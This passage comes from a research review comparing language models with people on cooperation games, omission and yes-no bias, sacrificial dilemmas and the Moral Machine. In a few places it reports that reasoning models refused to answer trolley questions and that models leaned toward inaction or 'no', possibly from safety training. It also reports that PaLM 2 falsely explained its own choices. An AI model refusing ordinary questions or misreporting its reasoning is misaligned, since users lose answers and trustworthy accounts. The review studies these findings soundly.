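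If the two kinds of case were equally common, the models would have chosen the altruistic option about 75% of the time and people about 50%. The whole difference would come from cases where the altruistic option was to do nothing. A model's advice to stay in a job the user hates may therefore reflect a tendency toward inaction more than toward self-sacrifice.

But a preference for inaction can't be the only cause, because it should also have made the models less altruistic than people when helping required action, and they were not. The simplest explanation is that the models tended towards both altruism and inaction. These tendencies reinforced each other when the altruistic option was to do nothing, and roughly cancelled out when it required action.

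The vignettes also differ in what they measure. Saving water in a drought is a clear case of cooperation, because one household's effort achieves little unless others join in. Staying in a useful job is closer to giving in the dictator game, because it helps people whatever anyone else does. A single result for all nine vignettes cannot show whether the models were especially altruistic, cooperative or both.

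Cheung and colleagues suggest that developers may have produced this altruism by training models to be helpful and avoid harm, as Dolan reports. That is plausible, but such training did not make later models equally cooperative in games against other players.

### Free-riding in public goods games

The public goods game turns a collective action problem into numbers. Each of *N* players starts with an amount *e* and contributes some part of it, *c*, to a common project. The total grows by a factor *α*, which is larger than 1 but smaller than *N*, and everyone gets an equal share of it. The payoff of player *i* is

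$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

Mei and colleagues gave each of four players $20, then doubled their contributions and split the total equally, so every dollar contributed returns 50 cents to each player. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $40. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player gets $50 and the others get $30 each. Free-riding, which means taking the benefit without contributing, earns each player the most, but if everyone does it, each ends up with only $20.

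Two early chatbots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both contributed more than people on average in Mei and colleagues' public goods game. The chatbots also played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of people. But GPT-4 always defected in the second round if the other player had defected in the first.

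Wang and colleagues' results were more mixed. DeepSeek-V3 contributed more to the common project than people did. Qwen2.5 7B contributed less, even though it had given more than people did in the dictator game, so a single measure of "prosociality" can be misleading.

The strongest evidence of free-riding comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6. Before each round, every player chose between a group in which members could pay to reward or punish one another and one in which they could not. The prompt explained the rules but gave the players no goal.

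The human figure in the table comes from a 2006 experiment with a similar design:

| Players | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Share contributed | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 94% | 0% |
| People | 18.3 | 92% | near 0% by the end |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 72% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 69% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 63% | 30% |
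| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 55% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 46% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 46% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 27% | 69% |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less than the others. Contributions among copies of o1-mini eventually fell to zero. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. It may have treated the game as a maths problem in which the goal was to maximise its own payoff. In that case, its free-riding would reflect how it interpreted the task more than a general lack of concern for others.

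More reasoning did not always mean smaller contributions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although they ran the high setting only once. The study tested reasoning models only from OpenAI, so it cannot show whether other companies' reasoning models behave the same way.

Only Llama 3.3 70B matched the human contributions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that people contributed 92% in an experiment that let them punish free-riders, but contribute only 37.7% on average in ordinary public goods games. GPT-4o's 69% falls between these two figures. The 92% figure is the closer comparison, because copies of GPT-4o chose the group with rewards and punishments 98% of the time.

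Models and people sustained cooperation differently. People punished others more often than they rewarded them (1.66 to 1), while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished anyone. Copies of a model that contributes reliably may have little reason to punish one another, but in a mixed group with a determined free-rider, this reluctance to punish could weaken cooperation.

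### Cooperation in newer models

Models released since then vary widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, near the middle of this range. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, its generation or whether it could reason. This weakens the claim that reasoning itself makes models uncooperative and suggests that the details of each company's training matter more.

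How selfish or cooperative a model looks also depends on the other player. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, with partners that followed different strategies. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with extortionist ones. Reputation mattered less, with cooperation rates of 61.9% for partners with a good reputation and 41.5% for those with a bad one.

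In repeated public goods games, people usually start by contributing a fair amount and then contribute less and less. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models for this decline. Eight contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none did in the last. Between the first and last rounds, seven models increased their contributions, three ended with exactly the same contribution, and one decreased its contribution.

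When the researchers replaced the models with a simple program that imitates people who contribute only if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%. The rules of the game therefore do not explain why most models' contributions did not decline. Contributions in human groups tend to decline because some members free-ride and many of the others give slightly less than the average they see. If a group of models has no free-riders and each member matches the others exactly, contributions do not start to fall.

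The option to punish raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison, in one case by 53% of the starting amount. A one-round test would have missed these differences, because most of the models resembled human players in the first round.

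## Harm done by acting and harm allowed by not acting

In the collective action vignettes, models almost always chose the altruistic option when it meant doing nothing. This suggests omission bias, a preference for harm from not acting over equal or smaller harm from acting. For example, a disease might kill 10 in every 10,000 children, while a vaccine that prevents it kills 5 in every 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine because they could not bear to cause a death shows omission bias, since refusing doubles the child's risk of death. Psychologists have studied such choices in people since around 1990.

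### Other reasons for doing nothing

Someone may also do nothing because of a moral rule, such as a rule against killing. Dilemmas in which a rule requires action help to separate rule-following from omission bias. For example, if a doctor has promised to tell a patient the truth, staying silent breaks the promise. A doctor who follows the rule will speak up, while one with a strong omission bias may not.

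Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Anyone who applies this principle will often choose inaction, so the principle is hard to tell apart from omission bias. A high rate of inaction is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

A preference for the status quo can also lead to inaction. In one kind of dilemma that Dolan describes, models had to say whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, and they were more likely than people to recommend keeping the law as it was. This could reflect omission bias or a preference for existing laws. Omission bias and a preference for the status quo lead to different choices when keeping things as they are requires action, as when a homeowner has to repair a roof to keep the house dry.

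Models do not seem to treat preset options consistently either. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested whether models kept a preset choice in two games. They kept it less often when the wording permitted them to keep it, and more often when it resembled an instruction. A trivial change in wording could make a model that had resisted the preset choice follow it.

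Yes–no bias, the last of these alternatives, is a tendency to favour the word "yes" or "no" regardless of the options themselves. If the question is "Should I intervene?", a model that favours "no" will appear to prefer inaction.

### One dilemma in two forms

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, illustrate their test for omission bias with an injured deer. A driver has hit the deer, which is suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver to decide whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the driver must decide whether to stop them.

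In both forms, "no" means that the driver does nothing, but the outcomes are opposite. The deer goes on suffering in the first form and dies quickly in the second. The two answers together give four possible results:

| "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" | "Will you stop your friend from killing the deer?" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently prefers that the deer dies |
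| No | Yes | Consistently prefers that the deer lives |
| No | No | Prefers inaction, whatever the outcome |
| Yes | Yes | Prefers action, whatever the outcome |

A single question could not show this, because someone who answers "no" to the first may have omission bias or may simply oppose killing the deer. Only their answer to the second distinguishes the two.

The second form also helps rule out one kind of status quo preference. A driver who wanted to keep the deer in its present condition would have to stop the friend. But a driver who dislikes interfering with a plan already under way would answer "no" twice, just like one with omission bias.

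The two questions cannot separate omission bias from yes–no bias, because a model that always answers "no" would also answer "no" to both. It would help to add a third question in which the friend is about to act and the model is asked, "Will the driver let them go ahead?" Here "no" means stopping the friend, so a model with omission bias would answer "yes", while a model biased towards the word "no" would still answer "no".

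### Comparisons with people

In the 13 moral dilemmas in Cheung and colleagues' first study, the option with the greater overall benefit broke a moral rule. The dilemmas included whether to allow a medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices at work. According to Dolan, the models' stronger preference for inaction did not depend on whether acting meant breaking a moral rule. Rule-following therefore cannot fully explain the models' answers, because a model that only followed rules would have acted whenever inaction broke one.

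In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues tested whether wording mattered by changing the question in the dilemmas while keeping the physical action the same. The models again preferred inaction more than people did, but most of them also leaned towards answering "no". The same model could therefore recommend an action under one wording and reject it when the question was reversed. People's answers were much more stable.

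An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception to the bias towards "no". GPT-4o still belonged to the group of models that preferred inaction. If it had no bias towards "no", that bias cannot have caused any preference for inaction it showed.

In the third study, Cheung and colleagues tested 491 people and the models on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. 404 Media gives a similar example, in which someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether they leave the call to help, and the other is whether they stay on it. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, and omission bias cannot explain it, because "no" means staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

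In these everyday cases, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, or about two to seven times the human gap. GPT-4o was one of the four, so its lack of the bias does not seem to extend to everyday dilemmas.

Because of these gaps, a model could recommend either reporting a colleague or keeping quiet, depending on whether the user asks "Should I report my colleague?" or "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" The studies did not test how users respond to the advice, so it is unknown how often this would change what people do.

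The results also make comparisons that use a single wording harder to interpret. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave models the same questions and answer options as people to make the comparison direct, and checked separately for biases caused by the format. Such checks are necessary because identical wording can still bias models and people in different directions.

### Whether post-training causes the biases

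In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the omission and yes–no biases. They tested the base and chatbot versions of Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed either bias strongly.

The comparison with Centaur shows that additional training does not always produce these biases, so the kind of training seems to matter. For example, a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests might also learn that "no" and "do nothing" are generally safe answers, although the study did not test this explanation.

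The base model's result is harder to interpret, because a model that only continues text may not respond to a vignette as a question. If it had answered "yes" half the time regardless of the question, it would have shown neither bias, but also no consistent moral judgement. Ruling this out would require checking whether its answers changed sensibly with the content of the dilemmas.

The study is good evidence that Meta's post-training introduced or strengthened the biases in Llama 3.1. It makes the same explanation plausible for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but a similar test would require their base models, which the developers have not released. Post-training has several steps, and the comparison cannot show which of them was responsible. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from this training.

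### The OMIT benchmark

Thirteen dilemmas are too few to show how omission bias varies among models and subjects. Lee and colleagues therefore built a larger test, called OMIT, with 218 scenarios, each in two mirrored forms like those of the deer dilemma. They had GPT-5 rewrite 680 ambiguous scenarios from an existing collection, which produced 657 usable pairs.

GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair five times, each time reasoning from a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. A scenario was kept only if at least one theory consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. The models under test were not told to use a particular moral theory and had to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation.

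The table combines Lee and colleagues' eight main models with five they added later:

| Model | Inaction in both forms | Action in both forms | Consistent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
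| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction in both forms 25% of the time and action in both forms 25% of the time, so the first column alone can be misleading. A better sign of a bias towards inaction is that a model chose inaction in both forms clearly more often than action in both forms. Ten of the thirteen models did so, while Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o chose action in both forms more often.

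GPT-4o's result is surprising because Cheung and colleagues' studies included that model. Its bias may have been weaker than the other three models', or the new scenarios may have been less likely to reveal it.

Lee and colleagues also selected the scenarios in a way that raised the rates. Their eight main models chose inaction in both forms in 30% of the selected scenarios on average, compared with 17% in a random sample of all 657. For the five additional models, the figures were 17% and 7.5%. The table therefore covers unusually contentious dilemmas, and the models would probably give more consistent answers to ordinary requests for moral advice.

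Lee and colleagues had no human sample. People might also choose inaction in both forms of many of these scenarios, so even Gemma's 55% does not show that Gemma has a stronger omission bias than people do.

In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model chose inaction in both forms less often. The difference was greatest for Llama 3.1, at 49% for the 8B model and 11% for the 70B model. Both are chatbot versions from the same developer, so post-training alone does not determine how strong the bias is.

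### Prompts that change the balance

Lee and colleagues also tested whether different prompts could reduce the bias in their eight main models. Asking the models to think step by step lowered the average share of answers that favoured inaction in both forms from 30% to 14%. Consistent answers rose by only 8 percentage points, however, and answers that favoured action in both forms rose by the same amount.

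Prompting models to state a general moral principle before deciding lowered the rate to 21%, but for Llama 3.1 8B, inaction in both forms rose from 49% to 90%.

Two other prompts made the average worse. The rate rose to 40% when the models gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again, and to 57% when they gave a tentative answer and then imagined the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to defend an answer once they have given it, so it is better for them to reason first. This explanation fits the averages, but the prompts also differed in other ways, such as how much writing they required.

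### The word "no" in newer models

Because "no" always means inaction in OMIT, some of the apparent omission bias could be a bias towards the word "no". It is unclear from evidence outside moral dilemmas how common such a bias is. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they favoured "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. People answering surveys tend instead to agree with whatever the question proposes.

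Braun's counts do not support this conclusion. The English part had 3,394 questions, each asked in several ways, including "Do you agree that this is a definition?" and "Do you disagree that this is a definition?" A consistent model answers "no" to one of these two, so its "no" answers should total 3,394. A bias towards "no" would make the total higher. GPT-4o's total was only slightly higher, at 3,453. The other four models' totals were between 2,374 and 2,712, which suggests that they lean towards "yes". Braun reached a different result by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question with choices of the second option in a neutral question, although answering "no" to the "disagree" question meant choosing the first option.

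The evidence on recent models is much more detailed for moral dilemmas. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. The main analysis covers eighteen, leaving out two about a vet that some models refused to answer. In separate runs, Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and also varied whether the prompt asked for "yes or no" or "no or yes".

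Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap when it answered without reasoning. With "yes or no" in the prompt, it was 91 percentage points less likely to support a course of action when doing so required a "yes" than when it required a "no". With "no or yes", the gap was 49 points. The average, 70 points, measures its preference for "no" regardless of word order. Its preference for whichever word was printed last added 21 points to the first gap and subtracted 21 from the second. These figures are uncertain because fewer than half of the planned question sets produced usable answers to every version.

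Sonnet 4.5 also chose inaction in both forms of 18% of OMIT's scenarios and almost never chose action in both. It leaned strongly towards "no" in Huang's test, so much of that 18% may come from a tendency to answer "no" rather than a preference for inaction.

Reasoning made the gap much smaller in some models, by 70 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 28 points in Claude Opus 5. With maximum reasoning, Opus 5 showed only small effects of the answer word, the order of the options and the labels. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning almost eliminated the preference for the last option, but the preference for "no" remained.

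Wording is most likely to change a model's answer when the model is nearly undecided, so a small gap does not always mean that the model is consistent. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no gap, which is good evidence of consistency. Gemini 3 Flash also had a gap near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so the wording had few chances to change its answers.

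Some newer models had the opposite tendency. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap was only 8 points when it answered without reasoning, which could be due to chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approving or opposing. This tendency measured 42 points, but it fell to between 7 and 13 points, no longer distinguishable from zero, when Huang used pairs of fully rewritten questions, as Cheung and colleagues had done.

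Huang found that yes–no bias persists in some recent models. The study did not measure omission bias or collect new answers from people, so it does not show whether those models prefer inaction more than people do.

Free-text answers keep a preference for the word "no" from affecting the results. Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of cases, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' ratings of how acceptable each option was, with a typical correlation of 0.87. If models answered OMIT's scenarios this way and still tended to choose inaction in both forms, a preference for the word "no" could not be the cause.

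## Sacrificing some people to save more

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can prevent several deaths only by causing another. Some people refuse because of omission bias, and others because they think it is wrong to kill an innocent person whatever the benefit. Psychologists usually call the choice to cause the death utilitarian, after the moral theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. But the word covers two attitudes, and a model can resemble people in one but not the other.

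### The switch and the footbridge

The trolley problem with the lever is known as the switch case. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five people is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. In both cases, intervening means that one person dies instead of five. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, point out two differences. The man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death in the switch case is a foreseeable side effect. The footbridge case also requires physical force against a person.

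Awad and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the sacrifice was more acceptable in the switch case in every country. The percentages are less certain than the ranking of the two cases, because about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), only 65% of participants approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and 27% in the footbridge case.

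The OpenAI models that Himmelreich tested mostly had the same order. All four nearly always answered Yes to the switch case when the prompt described it in full. The table shows how often they answered Yes to pushing the man:

| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Scene described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
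| o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o therefore drew the same distinction as people, but far more sharply. The figures for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, were low under the first two prompts partly because the models refused to answer 28% to 86% of the time. GPT-4o mini's 92% is hard to interpret because the model also answered "Yes" to the switch case when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so it may be biased towards "Yes".

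### Two meanings of "utilitarian"

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, separate two ways in which utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. It permits harming innocent people when this does more good overall (instrumental harm), and it requires equal concern for everyone, including distant strangers, even when this takes great personal sacrifice (impartial beneficence).

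Someone who gives away most of their income but would never push the man off the footbridge accepts impartial beneficence and rejects instrumental harm. Someone who would push him because they care little about his death may do the reverse. Kahane and colleagues found that the two attitudes were independent in the general public but closely linked among moral philosophers. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Answering Yes in the footbridge case is therefore poor evidence that the chooser cares equally about everyone.

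Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure both attitudes. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb or using political oppression for a limited period, as worded in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*.

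### The Greatest Good Benchmark

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. They worded the instructions in six ways, some with the scale reversed, and ran each version of each statement ten times. Averaging over the six versions reduces the effect of a preference for high numbers or for the first option. They discarded 5 of the 30 scores because the model's answers varied too much. The table shows the models with two usable scores:

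| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
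| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Lay people mildly disagreed with statements supporting impartial beneficence and with those supporting instrumental harm. Of the 14 models with a usable score for impartial beneficence, 10 scored significantly higher than lay people, and all 10 were above the neutral point. Of the 11 with a usable score for instrumental harm, 9 scored significantly lower than lay people.

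Marraffini and colleagues report that larger models score closer to people, but this holds only for impartial beneficence. On that measure, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B matched people, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower. On instrumental harm, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored more than a point below people, while the small Mistral 7B came closest.

The human baseline seems fairly reliable. It comes from only 282 people, most of them college-educated, but a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries produced similar averages of 3.88 and 3.38. Marraffini and colleagues also tested nine of the models on 90 new statements, which GPT-4 wrote and three experts checked. Most scores changed little, but there were no human answers to the new statements for comparison.

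Models may score low on instrumental harm only because developers train them to condemn torture and oppression. A model could reject statements that defend these practices without holding a general principle against sacrificing one person for several, so its answers to specific dilemmas might be quite different.

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 dilemmas, including many versions of the trolley problem, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini. The models chose to sacrifice someone in 64% of their answers, compared with an average of 52% for people, and GPT-4 and o3-mini did so more often than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was thus more willing than people to sacrifice someone in particular cases, although it rejected instrumental harm more strongly than people when it rated general statements.

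The 64% figure is rough. GPT-3.5 supplied 60% of the answers, and Engel and colleagues counted a refusal to decide as a decision not to intervene, which lowers the figure. Some of the human answers came from a website of deliberately absurd trolley problems. Even with these weaknesses, the two results still conflict. Kahane and colleagues note that people, too, often endorse general principles but do not follow them when judging particular cases. A model's score on the scale should not be used to predict what it will recommend in a specific emergency.

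### One answer where people give three

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a trolley problem with three options instead of the usual two. Of the 324 Iranian students who had answered it in an earlier study, 26.9% would push the man, 34% would flip the switch and 39.2% would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch.

That answer is common among people, but about two-thirds of the students chose something else. Replacing the students with either model would have missed the largest group, who would do nothing, and the quarter who would push. The researchers appear to have recorded only one answer from each model, so the study cannot show how much the models' answers vary.

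The same problem arises when the models agree with the majority. When asked only about the footbridge, both models chose not to push, as did 63% of the people who read the question in Persian and 65% of those who read it in English. Among those who read it in Arabic, a bare majority (106 of 211) would have pushed. A comparison of majority answers would count the Persian and English groups as matching the models, even though more than a third of each group did not give the models' answer.

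People and models also differed on whether to favor family. In one vignette, a hospital director can save their own son by moving him to another hospital, but the move will infect and kill nurses there. Although 47% of people would move him, both models opposed it. This fits the high scores for impartial beneficence in Marraffini and colleagues' study, since an impartial person would not put a son's life above a nurse's. It also fits a simple rule against causing deaths, or the fact that models have no children of their own.

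*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found the same pattern in real-life dilemmas. Models agreed with people when people largely agreed with one another, but failed to reproduce the range of views when people were divided, which is also when someone is most likely to want advice.

### The Moral Machine

The largest comparisons use the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from around the world. In each scenario, the brakes of a self-driving car fail and it must kill one of two groups. The groups can differ in nine ways, including their number, age, sex, species and whether they are crossing legally.

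Because each scenario varies several features at once, a single choice cannot show which one mattered. Researchers therefore vary the features at random and calculate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each. For species, it is

$$\text{AMCE} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{humans}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{pets})$$

with both probabilities averaged over the other features. If a chooser spares the humans in 80% of the scenarios that set humans against pets, the AMCE is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A chooser who ignores species scores 0, and one who always spares the humans scores 1.

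Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, was the first to apply this method to several models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 all favoured humans over pets, as people do, while Meta's Llama 2 was close to neutral. All but PaLM 2 preferred to save the larger group. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved the smaller group, it often falsely replied that this would result in fewer deaths, so its explanations could not be used to understand its choices.

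bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. Many of them shared the direction of human preferences but held them more strongly. The GPT-4 models are a clear example:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More people over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 | 0.6 |
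| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

An AMCE of 0.9 means that GPT-4 spared humans over pets about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for people. GPT-4 was therefore more uncompromising than the population as a whole, but it may not have been more uncompromising than a typical person, because the human figure averages over people who disagree with one another. If 80% of people always spared the humans and 20% always spared the pets, the human AMCE would be 0.6, even though every person was uncompromising. Takemoto's suggestion that models may be more uncompromising than people does not follow from these figures.

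Claude 3 Opus reversed two human preferences by favouring passengers over pedestrians and people of lower status over those of higher status. To measure overall closeness, bin Ahmad and Takemoto treated the nine AMCEs as coordinates and calculated the distance between each model and people. Newer versions were not reliably closer to people. For example, the distance doubled from 0.8 for Llama 3 8B to 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

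Size was a better predictor. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance between models' judgments and people's by about 21%. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Reasoning models were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

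### When "Case 1" becomes "(A)"

Takemoto's prompts labelled the two options "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" but kept the scenarios the same. Llama 2 7B then almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

They also found a fault in how Takemoto generated the scenarios. By their count, choosing Case 1 favoured the larger group in 6,256 of the 8,342 scenarios about group size, or 75%. A model that ignored the scenario and always answered "Case 1" would therefore have an AMCE of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 for saving more people. In the scenarios about passengers and pedestrians, each group always had the same label, so a preference for a label would look exactly like a preference for one of the groups.

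Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt, which varied the labels, order, punctuation and other details. The first column below shows how often an answer changed when only the labels did. The second shows how often the answer was the same under all 16 versions:

| Model | Changed by the new labels | Same under all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
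| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% |

The researchers concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold and that the models could not reason morally in these dilemmas. Misunderstanding the task does not explain the results of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, the model chose correctly in 99% of cases with the original labels and 94% with the new ones.

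However, their results for single features are less negative for Llama 3.1 70B. They selected scenarios in which the groups differed in only one main way, and counted an answer as changed if the model didn't give the same answer to all three versions of the prompt. A model that guessed at random would change its answer 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in 70% of the scenarios about men and women, but in only 22% of those about group size and 16% of those about humans and pets.

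The high figure for men and women is not necessarily a failure of moral reasoning. Someone who thinks sex should make no difference has no reason to prefer either group, so an irrelevant detail such as a label can decide the answer. Inconsistency is more worrying when a model should have a clear preference. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in 73% of the scenarios about group size when given the least familiar format, which listed Case 2 before Case 1.

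### Which findings the objection reaches

The objection is strongest against results for small models and against exact effect sizes. It also undermines the comparisons between pedestrians and passengers. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash moved from −0.7 to 0.7 on that measure after an update. They generated their scenarios with the earlier method, so the update may have changed only which label the model preferred.

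GPT-4's strongest preferences are harder to dismiss. A habit of choosing one label could produce an AMCE of only about 0.5 for group size, but GPT-4 reached 0.9. GPT-4 also kept several preferences when Oh and Demberg used balanced scenarios, although they did not test it with the reworded prompts. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that some larger models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but the evidence for most other preferences is weak.

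Takemoto's 2026 study followed the earlier method and mentioned Oh and Demberg's work only as a reason why other prompts might give different numbers, so it does not settle the matter. If small models rely more on labels, as Oh and Demberg's results suggest, part of the improvement with size could come from larger models responding more to the scenarios rather than having more human-like preferences.

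The relabelling objection does not apply directly to the Greatest Good Benchmark, which had no "Case 1" and "Case 2" and averaged over reversed scales. Himmelreich also tested the footbridge case with the answer order reversed, and GPT-4o still refused to push. The objection is stronger against the three-option trolley question, because the main comparison used only one wording and order.

Some other work from 2026 controls for the problem or measures it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two situations was morally worse and presented every pair in both orders. It notes that scenario order can also change people's moral judgements, and that researchers do not yet know whether such effects are larger in models. Some sensitivity to wording is therefore compatible with having moral preferences.

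*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested everyday dilemmas and found that superficial edits had little effect. Changing the point of view or the structure of the prompt, such as whether the verdict came before or after the explanation, had a larger effect. Unstable answers were concentrated in borderline cases. This suggests that superficial edits matter less in everyday dilemmas than in Oh and Demberg's tests, but the two studies used different dilemmas and models. A direct test would give current models balanced Moral Machine scenarios, with each pair in both orders and under both sets of labels.

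## How emotional cues change risk taking and generosity

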